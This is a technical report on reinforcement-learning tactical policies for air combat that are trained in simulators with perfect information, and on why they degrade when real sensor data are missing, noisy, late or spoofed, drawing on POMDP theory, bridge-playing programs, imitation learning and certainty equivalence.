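# Tactical policies trained with perfect information in simulators, and how they perform when real information is noisy, late or false

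## Tactical policies, simulators and what perfect information means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers use it to train tactical policies, which are learned rules that choose manoeuvres, targets, positions or timing in an engagement between fighter aircraft or ground units. Interest has grown quickly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) counted three Google Scholar entries with both "reinforcement learning" and "air combat" in the title for 2017, and 48 for 2023.

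Nearly all the trial and error happens in simulators, because a policy may need millions of engagements before it performs well, and it loses most of the early ones. Many of these simulators give the policy the exact position of every aircraft at every moment, which no radar, camera or radio link does. On a real aircraft, a policy that has only acted on exact data would have to act on data that are incomplete, noisy, late and sometimes false.

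### Learning by reward

An agent is a program that receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward at each time step. The reward is a number that the designer attaches to outcomes, such as +1 for shooting down the opponent and −1 for a loss. The state is everything true of the situation at that moment (positions, speeds, fuel, missiles in flight), and the observation is the part or version of the state that reaches the agent. A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current work it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to high reward become more likely.

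The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, define it as a tuple $(S, A, T, R, \gamma)$. Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. The transition function $T$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R$ gives the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state under a policy $\pi$ is the total discounted reward that the policy can expect from there:

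$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big]$$

Training aims to find the policy with the highest value. Even a discount factor close to 1 can make rewards a few seconds away count for much less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, a reward one hundred steps ahead counts for about 37% of the same reward now, and an agent that acts 50 times a second takes one hundred steps in two seconds.

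In a Markov decision process, the agent receives the state itself. In the partially observable version, it receives one of a set of possible observations, and a function $O(o \mid s)$ gives the probability of observation $o$ when the true state is $s$. Different states can produce the same observation. For example, a radar screen is empty both when the enemy is out of range and when the enemy is directly behind. Because the latest observation may not identify the state, a good policy has to use the agent's past observations and actions as well. The fully observed process is the special case in which the observation is always the true state.

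A tactical problem also needs an opponent, and some designers script one. Others use self-play, in which the agent fights copies of itself, so the opponent improves as the agent does. But when the simulator gives both sides the full state, hiding gains neither side anything and neither has to search, so the agent has no reason to learn concealment or reconnaissance.

### Tactics and vehicle control

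A tactical policy differs from the control system that keeps a vehicle stable, and most simulators for long-range air combat separate the two. *BVR Gym* (Scukins, Klein and colleagues, 2024) is an open simulator for combat beyond visual range, where opponents are tens of kilometres apart and pilots depend on sensors and data links. Its agent sets a heading, an altitude and a throttle position, and an autopilot flies the aircraft. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) makes the same separation. Every 0.4 seconds, its policy picks one of 15 heading changes (up to 45° either way), a change of altitude and a change of speed, and decides whether to fire. Conventional controllers, with separate settings for each aircraft type, turn these choices into movements of the control surfaces.

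In the AlphaDogfight Trials, by contrast, programs flew simulated F-16s in one-on-one gun fights by setting the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times a second. The US defence research agency DARPA ran the contest in 2020. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's entry, which took second place and used reinforcement learning for both tactics and flight control. Three learned policies flew the aircraft, each with its own style of fighting, and a learned selector chose which one was in charge.

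The choice of level changes the size of the learning problem. An AlphaDogfight engagement could last 300 seconds and involve up to 15,000 control actions. In the one-on-one scenario of BVR Gym, the agent decides once every ten seconds for at most 16 minutes, so it makes at most 96 decisions.

It also changes which information matters. A controller needs the aircraft's own attitude and airspeed to hold a turn, and onboard instruments measure both. The tactical policy that chooses the turn needs information about other aircraft, which their crews would rather not reveal. Poor information is therefore mainly a tactical problem, although errors in the aircraft's own navigation can affect both the controller and the tactical policy.

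### The four parts of perfect information

Perfect information here means an observation that equals the state. Such an observation is complete, accurate, current and not deliberately falsified. Any one of these properties can fail while the other three hold.

Completeness fails when something relevant is missing, as when an opponent flies outside the cone that a radar covers.

Information is inaccurate when the reported numbers differ from the true ones. In gun combat, even a small error can matter. Under the AlphaDogfight rules, an aircraft did damage while its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a cone 2° wide extending from the attacker's nose. The cone's radius is about 52 feet at a distance of 3,000 feet and about 9 feet at 500, so a position error of that size is enough to turn a hit into a miss.

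Information that arrives late is out of date. A radar track, for example, is a running estimate of an object's position and velocity, built from successive readings. If a teammate's track of an aircraft flying at 300 metres a second takes two seconds to arrive over the data link, the aircraft will by then be 600 metres from the position given in the track.

Honesty fails when somebody deliberately falsifies the observation. In spoofing, a transmitter sends false signals that a sensor or receiver accepts as genuine. The resulting observation can look complete, precise and prompt. Deception is also harder to represent in the mathematics above than the other failures are. A fixed function $O$ can represent gaps and random errors, and it can represent delay if the state includes the recent past. But a deceiver chooses the false reading based on what the policy will do with it.

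In this report, "perfect information" means only that the observation matches the present state. In game theory, it means that each player, when about to move, knows every move made so far, as in chess but not poker. A dogfight in which both pilots know each other's exact position but act at the same instant has perfect information in this report's sense but not in the game-theoretic one. In both senses, the opponent's next move is unknown.

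### The sim-to-real gap

A policy trained in a simulator usually does worse in the real world than it could have done. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, define this shortfall by comparing the trained policy with the best policy for the real environment. They work with costs. In terms of reward the formula reads

$$\text{Gap}(\pi_{\text{sim}}) = V^{*}_{\text{real}} - V^{\pi_{\text{sim}}}_{\text{real}}$$

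where $V^{*}_{\text{real}}$ is the best value that any policy could achieve in reality and $V^{\pi_{\text{sim}}}_{\text{real}}$ is the value that the trained policy achieves there. The best policy in this comparison has no better sensors than the trained one. It too must act on the history of noisy observations.

*A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) defines the gap differently, as a policy's performance in the simulator minus its real performance. This is easier to measure, because nobody has to know the best possible real policy, but it can overstate how much better training would help. For example, a hypothetical policy wins 90% of its simulated fights and 60% of its real ones, and no policy with the same sensors could win more than 70% of the real ones. The gap is 30 percentage points by the survey's definition and 10 by that of Hu and colleagues. The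 other 20 points come from reality being harder than the simulator, and no change in training will recover them.

Hu and colleagues also proved a bound on the gap for linear systems with Gaussian noise. If a policy is trained to do as well as possible in the worst member of a family of simulators, its gap grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{\delta H}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the number of steps in the task and $\delta$ measures the family's complexity. The proof assumes that the real environment belongs to the family. That assumption is false if every simulator gives the policy the exact state, however widely the designer varies wind, weight or engine thrust.

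Da and colleagues sort the causes of the gap into perception, action, dynamics and reward, and air combat simulators have examples of all four. In perception, the simulated observation often equals the state, while the real one is incomplete and contains sensor noise. In action, simulators tend to carry out commands instantly and offer a coarse set of them, whereas real machinery is continuous and takes time to respond. The dynamics differ when the same action in the same state leads to a different result. Scukins and colleagues, for example, had to base their missile model on open-source estimates because the performance of real missiles is classified. The reward can also measure the wrong thing. The AlphaDogfight environment rewarded an aircraft for holding its opponent inside the firing cone, but Pope and colleagues point out that the agent was not actually taking shots.

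Perfect information is a fault in how a simulator models perception, and a simulator can have it while being excellent in other respects. In these papers, "high-fidelity" mostly refers to an environment's flight physics. The AlphaDogfight environment and BVR Gym both run on JSBSim, an open-source flight dynamics model with a good reputation for accuracy. JSBSim models how an aircraft moves but doesn't determine how well anyone else can detect that motion.

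### What simulators give their agents

The AlphaDogfight environment gave agents nearly perfect information. Besides data on its own aircraft, each agent received its opponent's position, velocity, attitude, rates of rotation and remaining health, all "without modeled sensor noise", according to Pope and colleagues. No fighter has a sensor that measures remaining health, meaning how much more damage an enemy can take. Lockheed Martin's agent beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course by five fights to none. The result is good evidence of skill in manoeuvring on exact data, but no evidence of skill in finding or tracking an opponent, because the agent never had to do either. The contest was a precursor to DARPA's work with real aircraft, which led to flights on the X-62A, a modified F-16.

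BVR Gym is a more mixed case. In the one-on-one scenario, Scukins and colleagues acknowledge that a real radar has limited precision and range and is vulnerable to electronic countermeasures, but they treat the enemy's location as "known without any interference". An enemy missile is too small for an aircraft's radar to follow at long range, so the agent receives its launch point but never its current position. However, the agent's observation includes the launch itself, which a real crew would need a warning sensor to detect from the flash. After training, the agent won more fights than it lost, against a single scripted opponent and from the same starting positions each time.

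These two are typical of the field. Pierron and Lahire tabulate how 22 studies use radar and list "None" for 11 of them, one of which is a navigation study with no opponent to detect. Three more use a simulator called WUKONG, in which, according to Pierron and Lahire, the opponent is always perfectly visible and radar matters only for locking on and guiding missiles. In total, 14 of the 22 studies put no real limit on what the policy can observe of its enemy. The other eight model some form of detection or partial observation, often a simplified one.

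Two simulators from 2026 go further. BVR Sim, released in August, keeps a list of detected enemies for each aircraft, sets radar characteristics by aircraft type, and lets a policy fire only at a target that its aircraft is tracking. Wijesundara, Baisero and colleagues (2026) built AeroJAX, a team dogfighting environment from May, to test a training algorithm in *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each aircraft in AeroJAX sees through a limited cone that tilts and rolls with the airframe, so an aircraft that banks away may lose its target. The chance of detecting a target within the cone depends on distance, and teammates can share targets only within communication range.

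Both are a clear advance on completeness but offer less on the other three parts. As their designers describe them, the sensing models determine whether an aircraft detects something, but don't represent how inaccurate, old or false the resulting data might be. Once an AeroJAX aircraft detects an enemy, its observation includes the enemy's relative position, heading, speed and, again, health.

The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, approached the subject through mission planning. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) connected learning algorithms to AFSIM, a standard combat simulator of the US Department of Defense, and trained agents on what they call highly simplified missions against air defences. The agents learned to cooperate, with strike aircraft exploiting the effects of jammers and decoys on a surface-to-air missile site. The study thus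 treated bad information as a weapon to use on the enemy. Zhang and colleagues expect trained algorithms to cope fairly easily with changes in the number and location of assets, but an algorithm that can handle a missile site in a new place may still fail when a report puts the site in the wrong place.

### Why designers choose full information

The standard reason for training with perfect information is that it makes learning easier. Pierron and Lahire write that full observability simplifies learning and speeds up convergence, but leaves out the noise and uncertainty of real engagements. The claimed benefit is very plausible, but the training times they collect can't confirm or refute it because the hardware and tasks differed. Lockheed Martin's low-level policies, which had the full state, took nearly a month to train. A 2023 system by Bae and colleagues, which had a noisy forward-facing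 radar, took 18 to 21 days for each type of agent.

Greco (2026), a thesis on learned dogfighting, found that training became less stable as realism increased, and more sensitive to its starting point and to details of the reward. The added realism included partial observability, randomised objectives, more varied scenarios and adversarial opponents, and the finding does not isolate how much of the instability came from partial observability.

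The best argument for full information is probably that it helps with credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a result. In BVR Gym's one-on-one scenario, every reward is zero until the end, when the agent gets +1 or −1, so an agent that loses has to trace the loss back through as many as 96 decisions. If it sees the full state throughout, similar actions in similar situations should on average lead to similar results. When part of the state is hidden, the same action after the same observation may lead to a win on one occasion and a loss on the next, only because of an aircraft the agent could not detect. The agent then needs more engagements to average out these differences in outcome.

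Limited computing power also encourages researchers to keep simulations simple. Scukins and colleagues trained their missile-evasion agent in about a day on ten processors and one consumer graphics card, and warn that a larger observation space could lengthen this considerably. For the one-on-one scenario, they had already automated the missile launch and fixed the starting positions to keep the problem small. Zhang and colleagues recommend tuning simulations to balance speed against transferability to the real world. How much speed is lost depends on what is modeled. With its detection limits in place, BVR Sim still runs 104 simulated seconds per real second in one-on-one combat, and 22 with ten aircraft a side, on a single desktop machine, so a basic radar model evidently need not make a simulator slow. A faithful radar model is harder to build because the performance of military radars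 is mostly classified, so open researchers could not copy it.

Designers need not give the full state to the policy. Many team-training methods use a critic, a second network that estimates value during training and is not needed afterwards. The critic can receive privileged information, meaning true state data that is available in the simulator but will be absent in use, while the policy learns from its own limited observations. Wijesundara and colleagues train this way, with the critic's inputs varying by environment. This provides some of the help with credit assignment that full information gives, without making the policy depend on that information. Designers can also vary the simulator's properties, including sensor noise, from one engagement to the next, a technique called domain randomisation.

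## Why a policy trained with full information fails when information is missing

A policy that receives the true state at every step has no need to gather information. In a fully observed simulator, searching, hedging, waiting for better information and hiding use up time and fuel or worsen the agent's position, and they usually bring no benefit. The agent therefore learns to avoid them, and it continues to avoid them in real conditions where they would help.

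### An attack from north or south

In a simple example, an attacker comes from the north or the south with equal chance, and a defender can guard only one side. The defender gets a reward of 1 for guarding the right side and 0 for guarding the wrong one. Before choosing, the defender can send a scout, which reveals the attacker's side but reduces the reward by 0.2.

In a simulator with perfect information, the defender's observation already includes the attacker's side. Guarding that side at once earns 1.0. Scouting first earns 0.8, because scouting carries a penalty and gives the defender no new information. The defender occasionally tries scouting during training and loses 0.2 each time, so the finished policy never scouts and scores 1.0.

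When the attacker's side is removed from the observation, the policy still picks a side, since that is all it has learned to do. It is right half the time, so it scores 0.5. A policy that scouted first and then guarded the side the scout reported would score 0.8.

The score has fallen by 0.5, and the fall splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{1.0 - 0.5}_{\text{total fall}} = \underbrace{(1.0 - 0.8)}_{\text{missing information}} + \underbrace{(0.8 - 0.5)}_{\text{training}}$$

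Any policy would lose the 0.2, because no policy can do better than 0.8 without sensors. The training causes the other 0.3 of the loss. The sim-to-real gap here is 0.5 by Da and colleagues' definition and 0.3 by Hu and colleagues' definition.

Suppose that the defender has a sensor that names the right side with probability $q$. The trained policy treats the reading as the truth and scores $q$. Scouting still scores 0.8, so it wins when $q$ is below 0.8. (With a scout that costs $c$, it wins when $c < 1 - q$.)

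| Sensor accuracy $q$ | Trained policy | Best policy | Lost to missing information | Lost to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

At 0.9, the policy trained on perfect information is the best possible, even though its training included no wrong readings. Poor information therefore doesn't always make full-information training harmful. The training does harm when the information is bad enough, and easy enough to improve, that a different kind of action would have been better.

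The trained policy also would not hedge or wait, even when either would help. Suppose the defender could stand between the two sides and score 0.7 wherever the attack came. That would be 0.3 worse than the best choice in the simulator, but 0.2 better than a blind guess. If the attacker became visible after a delay that lowered the score by 0.1, waiting would score 0.9, which is better than even scouting. If the simulator also gives the opponent the true state, the policy does not learn to hide either.

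### Averaging over the possibilities

One obvious repair is to keep what the agent learned with full information and combine it with an honest account of what it doesn't know. That account is a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states given everything observed so far. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, a 2014 survey of methods for partially observable Markov decision processes, sets out how the best action depends on the belief $b$:

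$$Q^{*}(b,a) = R(b,a) + \gamma \sum_{z} \Pr(z \mid b,a)\, V^{*}(b_{a,z})$$

Here $R(b,a)$ is the expected immediate reward of action $a$, $z$ is the next observation, and $b_{a,z}$ is the belief after taking $a$ and observing $z$. $V^{*}$ is the value of acting optimally from then on. Solving this exactly is rarely practical because the description of $V^{*}$ can grow exponentially with the number of possible observations.

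Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995) introduced a shortcut, now called QMDP, in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. It takes the action values for the fully observed problem and averages them over the belief:

$$Q_{\text{QMDP}}(b,a) = \sum_{s} b(s)\, Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$$

QMDP is better than acting as if one state were certain. In the example, it would hedge by standing in the middle, which averages 0.7, because guarding either side averages only 0.5. But it can't account for the value of gaining information.

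QMDP gives observations no value because of the shape of its value function. Let $p$ be the probability that the attacker is in the north. A defender who has to choose now has an expected score of $\max(p, 1-p)$, which is 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5 and 1 when the defender is certain. Plotted against $p$, this score forms a V, so an observation that moves the belief from the middle towards either end raises it. At $p = 0.5$, a perfect observation raises it from 0.5 to 1. QMDP instead values the future at the average of the full-information values, which is 1 whatever $p$ is. That plot is a flat line, so an observation that changes $p$ does not raise the value.

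The same holds in general. The true value function is convex in the belief, so information never lowers the expected value. QMDP's estimate of the future is linear in the belief, and the possible beliefs after an observation average to the belief before it, so by that estimate the expected gain from any observation is zero.

QMDP also overvalues delay, because its formula assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after one step. In the north-or-south problem it values scouting at $-0.2 + 1 = 0.8$, so it does send the scout, but this value doesn't depend on what the scout learns. If the defender could also wait for a step, at a penalty of 0.1 and without learning anything, QMDP would value waiting at 0.9 and choose it over scouting. The belief would be unchanged at the next step, so QMDP would keep waiting until the attack arrived.

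How much this matters depends on whether the policy gets the information it needs without seeking it. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) notes that methods of this type work quite well when the actions that earn reward also supply the information needed. A fighter closing on a target, for example, may well get a better radar picture of it without having planned to. But turning away to search an empty part of the sky earns nothing except information, so QMDP would never choose it for that reason. Later approximations account for some of the value of information. The Fast Informed Bound, which the 2014 survey also describes, includes the next observation in its calculation. This gives a closer estimate of the true value but takes more computation.

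### Strategy fusion in card games

Designers of bridge programs faced a related problem in the 1990s. Bridge players can't see all the cards, but a computer can solve a deal quickly if every card is face up. The programs therefore dealt the hidden cards at random many times, solved each deal face up, and played the card that did best on average. Frank and Basin (1996) showed in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* that this method must lead to suboptimal play, however good the sample of deals, and identified two separate causes.

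One problem is strategy fusion. A player has to follow the same strategy in all situations that look the same, but the face-up solver uses a different strategy for each and averages the results, as if the player could switch between them. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave, 2024) formally defines strategy fusion as a policy acting differently after two histories that the player can't tell apart. The other problem, non-locality, arises because a better-informed opponent can steer the play, so the value of a position may depend on parts of the game that the solver ignores.

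*GIB* (Ginsberg, 2011) gives an example from the bridge program of the same name. The program must choose among four lines of play without knowing which opponent holds a certain queen. Line A works if West has the queen, line B works if East has it, line C postpones the guess, and line D works in either case. The program correctly rates A and B at 50% and D at 100%. But it also rates C at 100%, because it evaluates each line on deals with all the cards face up, where it always guesses correctly. It therefore picks between C and D at random, even though C works only half the time if the program learns nothing before it has to guess.

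Reasoning from full information can still produce strong play, even when it falls well short of what is possible. GIB solved 55.6% of 180 difficult test deals, against 18.3% for the rival program Bridge Baron, and finished twelfth in a 1998 contest against 34 of the world's best card players. Ginsberg reports that some of its mistakes on the test deals came from failing to gather information, but most came from failing to combine several chances of success, which is a form of hedging. In *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank, Basin and Matsubara, 1998), the sampling method solved 66% of a different set of bridge problems, while a method designed for hidden cards solved over 95%.

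Strategy fusion can also make a player too cautious. In an example by Arjonilla and colleagues, the first player can leave the game and take −0.6, or play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who will not see the move. Playing is worth 0 on average if both sides mix their moves evenly. A face-up solver, however, lets the opponent see the move and always beat it, so it values playing at −1 and chooses to leave. Similarly, an aircraft trained only against opponents who could see everything could withdraw from an even fight because its policy gives no value to its own concealment.

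To reduce strategy fusion, Arjonilla and colleagues postpone the face-up assumption. Their algorithm accounts for hidden information during the first $d$ moves and solves the game face up only after that. They prove that a larger $d$ never increases the number of situations with strategy fusion, that some larger $d$ always reduces it, and that in a finite game, looking ahead to the end eliminates strategy fusion. A larger $d$ needs many more samples, so a designer has to balance errors from strategy fusion against errors from too few samples.

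### Copying a teacher that sees everything

Designers often train in two stages: a teacher policy learns with the full state, and a student that receives only realistic observations then learns to copy it. The student never sees the hidden state, which seems to remove the problem. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) showed in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* that it doesn't. They proved that a student which copies perfectly ends up with the average of the teacher's behaviour over all the states that look alike to it:

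$$\pi_{\text{student}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(s) \mid \text{the student observes } o\big]$$

The resulting difference between the two policies is called the imitation gap. In the north-or-south problem, the teacher guards north in half the episodes and south in the other half. The student learns the average of these actions, so it guards each side with probability one half and scores 0.5. It doesn't learn to scout, because the teacher never scouted.

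Copying can do worse than this. In Weihs and colleagues' Poisoned Doors problem, an agent faces $N$ doors. The first hides a reward of 1 but opens only with a code, which the agent must discover by trial and error. The others open freely, and one of them, chosen at random each time, hides a reward of 2, while each of the rest gives a reward of −2. A teacher that knows the good door opens it and gets 2. Without that knowledge, the best policy is to enter the code and get 1. A student that copies the teacher picks at random among the free doors, for an expected reward of $-2(N-3)/(N-1)$. With four doors that is −0.67, which is 2.67 below the teacher. Missing information accounts for 1.00 of this gap and copying for 1.67.

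In experiments on this task, pure imitation scored −0.59. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the student's own observations scored 0 because it almost never found the code. Training on realistic observations can therefore also fail when the agent has to find a long sequence of correct actions by chance. The proposed method, which copies the teacher only where the student can reproduce its choices and learns from reward elsewhere, scored 1.

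Weihs and colleagues designed Poisoned Doors to expose the gap, but it was small on some other tasks. In a maze task called WallCrossing, imitating an all-seeing teacher scored 0.96 out of 1, their own method 0.97 and reinforcement learning alone only 0.09. But in a search task where they varied how far the teacher could see, the student did almost as well as possible when the teacher saw exactly as far as the student, and much worse when the teacher saw even slightly further.

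*RAIL* (2026) reports that a student does better when the teacher also corrects it in situations the student reached by itself, but that this doesn't remove the mismatch in information between them. *RAIL* instead changes the teacher so that a student can reproduce its behavior, and in two of the test environments the student then fully matched the teacher. Teacher-student methods like this are among the main remedies for poor information, and their success depends on how the teacher uses knowledge the student lacks.

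### When acting on the best estimate is optimal

There is an important class of problems in which full-information design costs nothing. In these, the next state is a linear function of the present state and the action, the cost is quadratic (it grows with the square of the error and of the control effort), and all the noise is Gaussian. Hu and colleagues' bound on the sim-to-real gap concerns such systems, and they give the best policy as

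$$u_t = -K\hat{x}_t$$

where $u_t$ is the action and $\hat{x}_t$ is the mean of the belief. A Kalman filter, a procedure that corrects a running estimate with each new measurement, computes this mean. The matrix $K$ is the one that would be optimal if the controller could see the state exactly. Designers can therefore solve the problem with perfect information, build the best estimator they can, and connect the two. Control theorists call this property certainty equivalence.

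It is a surprising result. As the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, an estimate that minimises estimation error need not minimise the cost of control, so the substitution needs a separate proof. A one-step case shows why it works. A vehicle is at an unknown distance $x$ from its proper place, with mean $\hat{x}$ and variance $\sigma^2$. It moves by $u$ and pays $(x+u)^2 + ru^2$. The expected cost is

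$$(\hat{x}+u)^2 + ru^2 + \sigma^2$$

The uncertainty adds $\sigma^2$ to the cost whatever $u$ is, so the best move is $-\hat{x}/(1+r)$, the same as if $x$ were known to equal $\hat{x}$. In the terms of the north-or-south example, the whole loss comes from missing information rather than from training.

If estimation and control could be designed separately in tactical problems, perfect information in the simulator would be harmless as long as the real aircraft had a good tracking system. According to Shaviv and Oshman (2017) in *Estimation-Guided Guidance and Its Implementation via Sequential Monte Carlo Computation*, missile guidance laws traditionally assume that this separation is valid, although nobody has proved it for realistic engagements.

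### The conditions that tactical problems break

Shima, Oshman and Shinar (2002) list the conditions under which the proof holds: linear dynamics, unbounded control, quadratic cost, Gaussian noise, and a controller with access to all past measurements and actions. Tactical problems commonly violate all five.

The cost function is seldom quadratic. If north is +1, south is −1 and the defender believes they are equally likely, the mean of its belief is 0. The middle would then be the best position under a quadratic cost function, but it may be worth nothing in an engagement. Shaviv and Oshman score an interceptor by the probability that it passes within its warhead's effective range, so a miss just outside that range counts the same as a miss by a kilometre. The belief is often not Gaussian either. When a target is about to turn hard left or hard right, the belief has two peaks, and the mean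 falls between them, where the target is unlikely to be.

Aircraft and missiles can turn only so hard, so their controllers have to leave room for errors in advance. With unlimited acceleration, a controller could correct any error as soon as it discovered it. Shaviv and Oshman cite two earlier studies in which limited acceleration was the only departure from the ideal conditions, and in both, accounting for the uncertainty improved performance.

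Non-linear sensing matters because it lets actions affect what the agent will learn. This is called the dual effect, and scouting is a pure case of it. In the AeroJAX simulator, an aircraft that banks also moves its sensor cone, so each turn is partly a decision about what to observe. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts the history of a classic theorem by Bar-Shalom and Tse, which held that, for linear dynamics and quadratic cost, certainty equivalence is valid if and only if actions do not influence the size of future estimation errors. Derpich and Yüksel later found a counterexample to the "only if" half, so acting on the estimate is not always a mistake when there is a dual effect. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) examines systems in which the measurement depends on the product of state and action.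 In these systems, acting on the estimate is sometimes optimal and sometimes suboptimal, and in some cases it is a local maximum of the cost, so any small change of action would be an improvement.

The condition about past measurements fails in teams because their members have different sensors and can't share everything. All these theorems also assume that disturbances are random, but an opponent chooses its manoeuvres and may send deceptive reports.

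In *A Unified Estimation–Guidance Framework Based on Bayesian Decision Theory*, Mudrik and Oshman (2026) start from a guidance law for an interceptor chasing an evading target. The law comes from game theory and assumes perfect information, so the problem they describe does not arise from neural networks. At each moment, the law calculates how far the interceptor would miss the target if neither side manoeuvred again. If the predicted miss is large, the law commands full acceleration to one side or the other, depending on the sign of the miss. If it is small enough, any command will still lead to a hit. The law guarantees a direct hit when the data are exact and the interceptor is more agile than the target.

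Noisy data may leave it unclear which case the interceptor is in. If the possible cases are "any command will do" and "full left", it should go full left, which works in both. If they are "full left" and "full right", acting on the best estimate means committing fully to one, and the wrong choice can be disastrous. The two situations may have the same best estimate and differ only in how the probability is spread around it, so a law that receives only the estimate can't distinguish between them.

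Mudrik and Oshman instead weigh each command by its expected cost over the whole belief. This follows a more general theorem that does hold for non-linear and non-Gaussian problems. Under that theorem, designers may still build the estimator separately, but the decision rule must account for the full probability distribution. When several commands are equally good, their law picks the one that will give the best information about the target. It consistently outperformed the original law in their simulations.

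## Missing and noisy sensor data

Mudrik and Oshman's decision rule evaluates each command over the whole belief. On an aircraft, sensors and tracking software first compute that belief in several steps, and each step adds errors. Some errors shrink as readings accumulate, but others persist and are usually harder to handle.

### From sensor to policy

The steps are detection, association, tracking and observation. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes most of them in detail for a policy trained to fly a 2.9 kg fixed-wing drone into other drones. The drone finds its targets using only one forward-facing camera. The policy sets the throttle and control surfaces directly, so it handles both tactics and vehicle control.

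Detection means deciding whether a reading contains an object. The interceptor's software draws a box around anything that looks like a drone and attaches a confidence score. It can miss a real drone or report one that isn't there. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) lists similar faults in fighter sensors. Radar warning receivers, which listen for enemy radars, can indicate threats that don't exist, and infrared cameras can lose a target that contrasts poorly with the sky.

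A detection can also be real but ambiguous. A radar measures distance by timing an echo. If it sends 10,000 pulses a second, an echo from beyond 15 km returns after the next pulse has left, so an aircraft at 20 km may appear to be at 5 km. Radar measurements of velocity have a similar ambiguity.

A single camera has to infer distance from apparent size:

$$Z = \frac{fW}{w}$$

Here $Z$ is the distance, $f$ the focal length in pixels, $W$ the target's true width and $w$ its width in the image. In the interceptor's camera, a drone 1.7 metres wide and 100 metres away is about 19 pixels wide. Van Hamersveld and colleagues model the noise in that width with a standard deviation of 4 pixels, which makes the distance uncertain by about 21 metres. The sideways error is only 0.7 metres. At 20 metres, the error in distance falls to about half a metre.

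Association means assigning each detection to an object. When two aircraft cross, the software may swap their tracks, or it may attach a false detection to a real track. The interceptor does almost no association. It adds every detection with a confidence score above 0.3 to the same track, so a bird can become the target.

The interceptor tracks its target with a Kalman filter, which combines detections over time and updates its estimate 50 times a second. During a gap in detections, the filter relies on prediction alone, and its estimated uncertainty grows. If the target turns during the gap, the prediction may be so far off that the aircraft loses the track.

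The last step turns the track into an observation. Search notes that a fighter's sensors could produce megabits of data a second, while fewer than 100 numbers may be enough to describe an opponent's state, so designers have to decide how to reduce the data. The interceptor's observation has 38 numbers, including the target's estimated position and velocity, the filter's uncertainty about both, and the time since the last detection. The policy therefore receives a rough summary of the belief as well as a best guess.

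The aircraft's estimate of its own position can also be wrong. Without satellite positioning, an aircraft relies on inertial navigation, which adds up measured accelerations and rotations. Search gives its drift as 0.8 nautical miles an hour or worse. At a steady rate, that is about 250 metres after ten minutes. This error doesn't affect targets on the aircraft's own radar, which measures their position relative to the aircraft, but it does put a missile site stored on a map out of place by the same distance.

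Wrong maps can cause failures even without a learned policy. In one of Search's simulated missions, an F-16 without satellite positioning had to reach a safe point while avoiding missile sites. A conventional autopilot reached it reliably when its map of the sites was correct, but only sometimes when the map was wrong. In some failures, the aircraft entered a missile's range because its own sensor had not detected the site's new position.

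### Which errors average out

If a sensor takes $N$ readings of a stationary object, and each has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$ plus the same constant bias $b$, the typical error of the average is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}}$$

When $\sigma$ is 100 metres and there is no bias, averaging 100 readings reduces the error to 10 metres. With a bias of 50 metres, the error falls only to 51 metres, and more readings cannot bring it below 50.

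Many real errors fall between these extremes because they last for a while and then change. For example, the interceptor's detector may leave a drone's wings out of its box for several frames in a row, which makes the drone look too far away. Van Hamersveld and colleagues model this as an error that persists for about a second. The table shows how much of a 100-metre error would remain after averaging 50 readings a second.

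| Averaging time | Independent error | Error lasting about 1 second | Constant bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading | 100 m | 100 m | 100 m |
| 1 second | 14 m | 86 m | 100 m |
| 10 seconds | 4.5 m | 42 m | 100 m |
| 60 seconds | 1.8 m | 18 m | 100 m |

Readings from a minute ago are of little use because a target in combat moves, so only the first rows are realistic. A filter running for one second removes most of the independent error but very little of the persistent error.

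During a gap in the sensor data, the interceptor has no new measurements to average. The hardest target manoeuvre in its main simulated tests was an acceleration of 4.6 metres per second squared. If the target begins this manoeuvre as a gap starts, it will be 4.5 metres from its predicted position after 1.4 seconds. The interceptor has to pass within 3 metres of the target.

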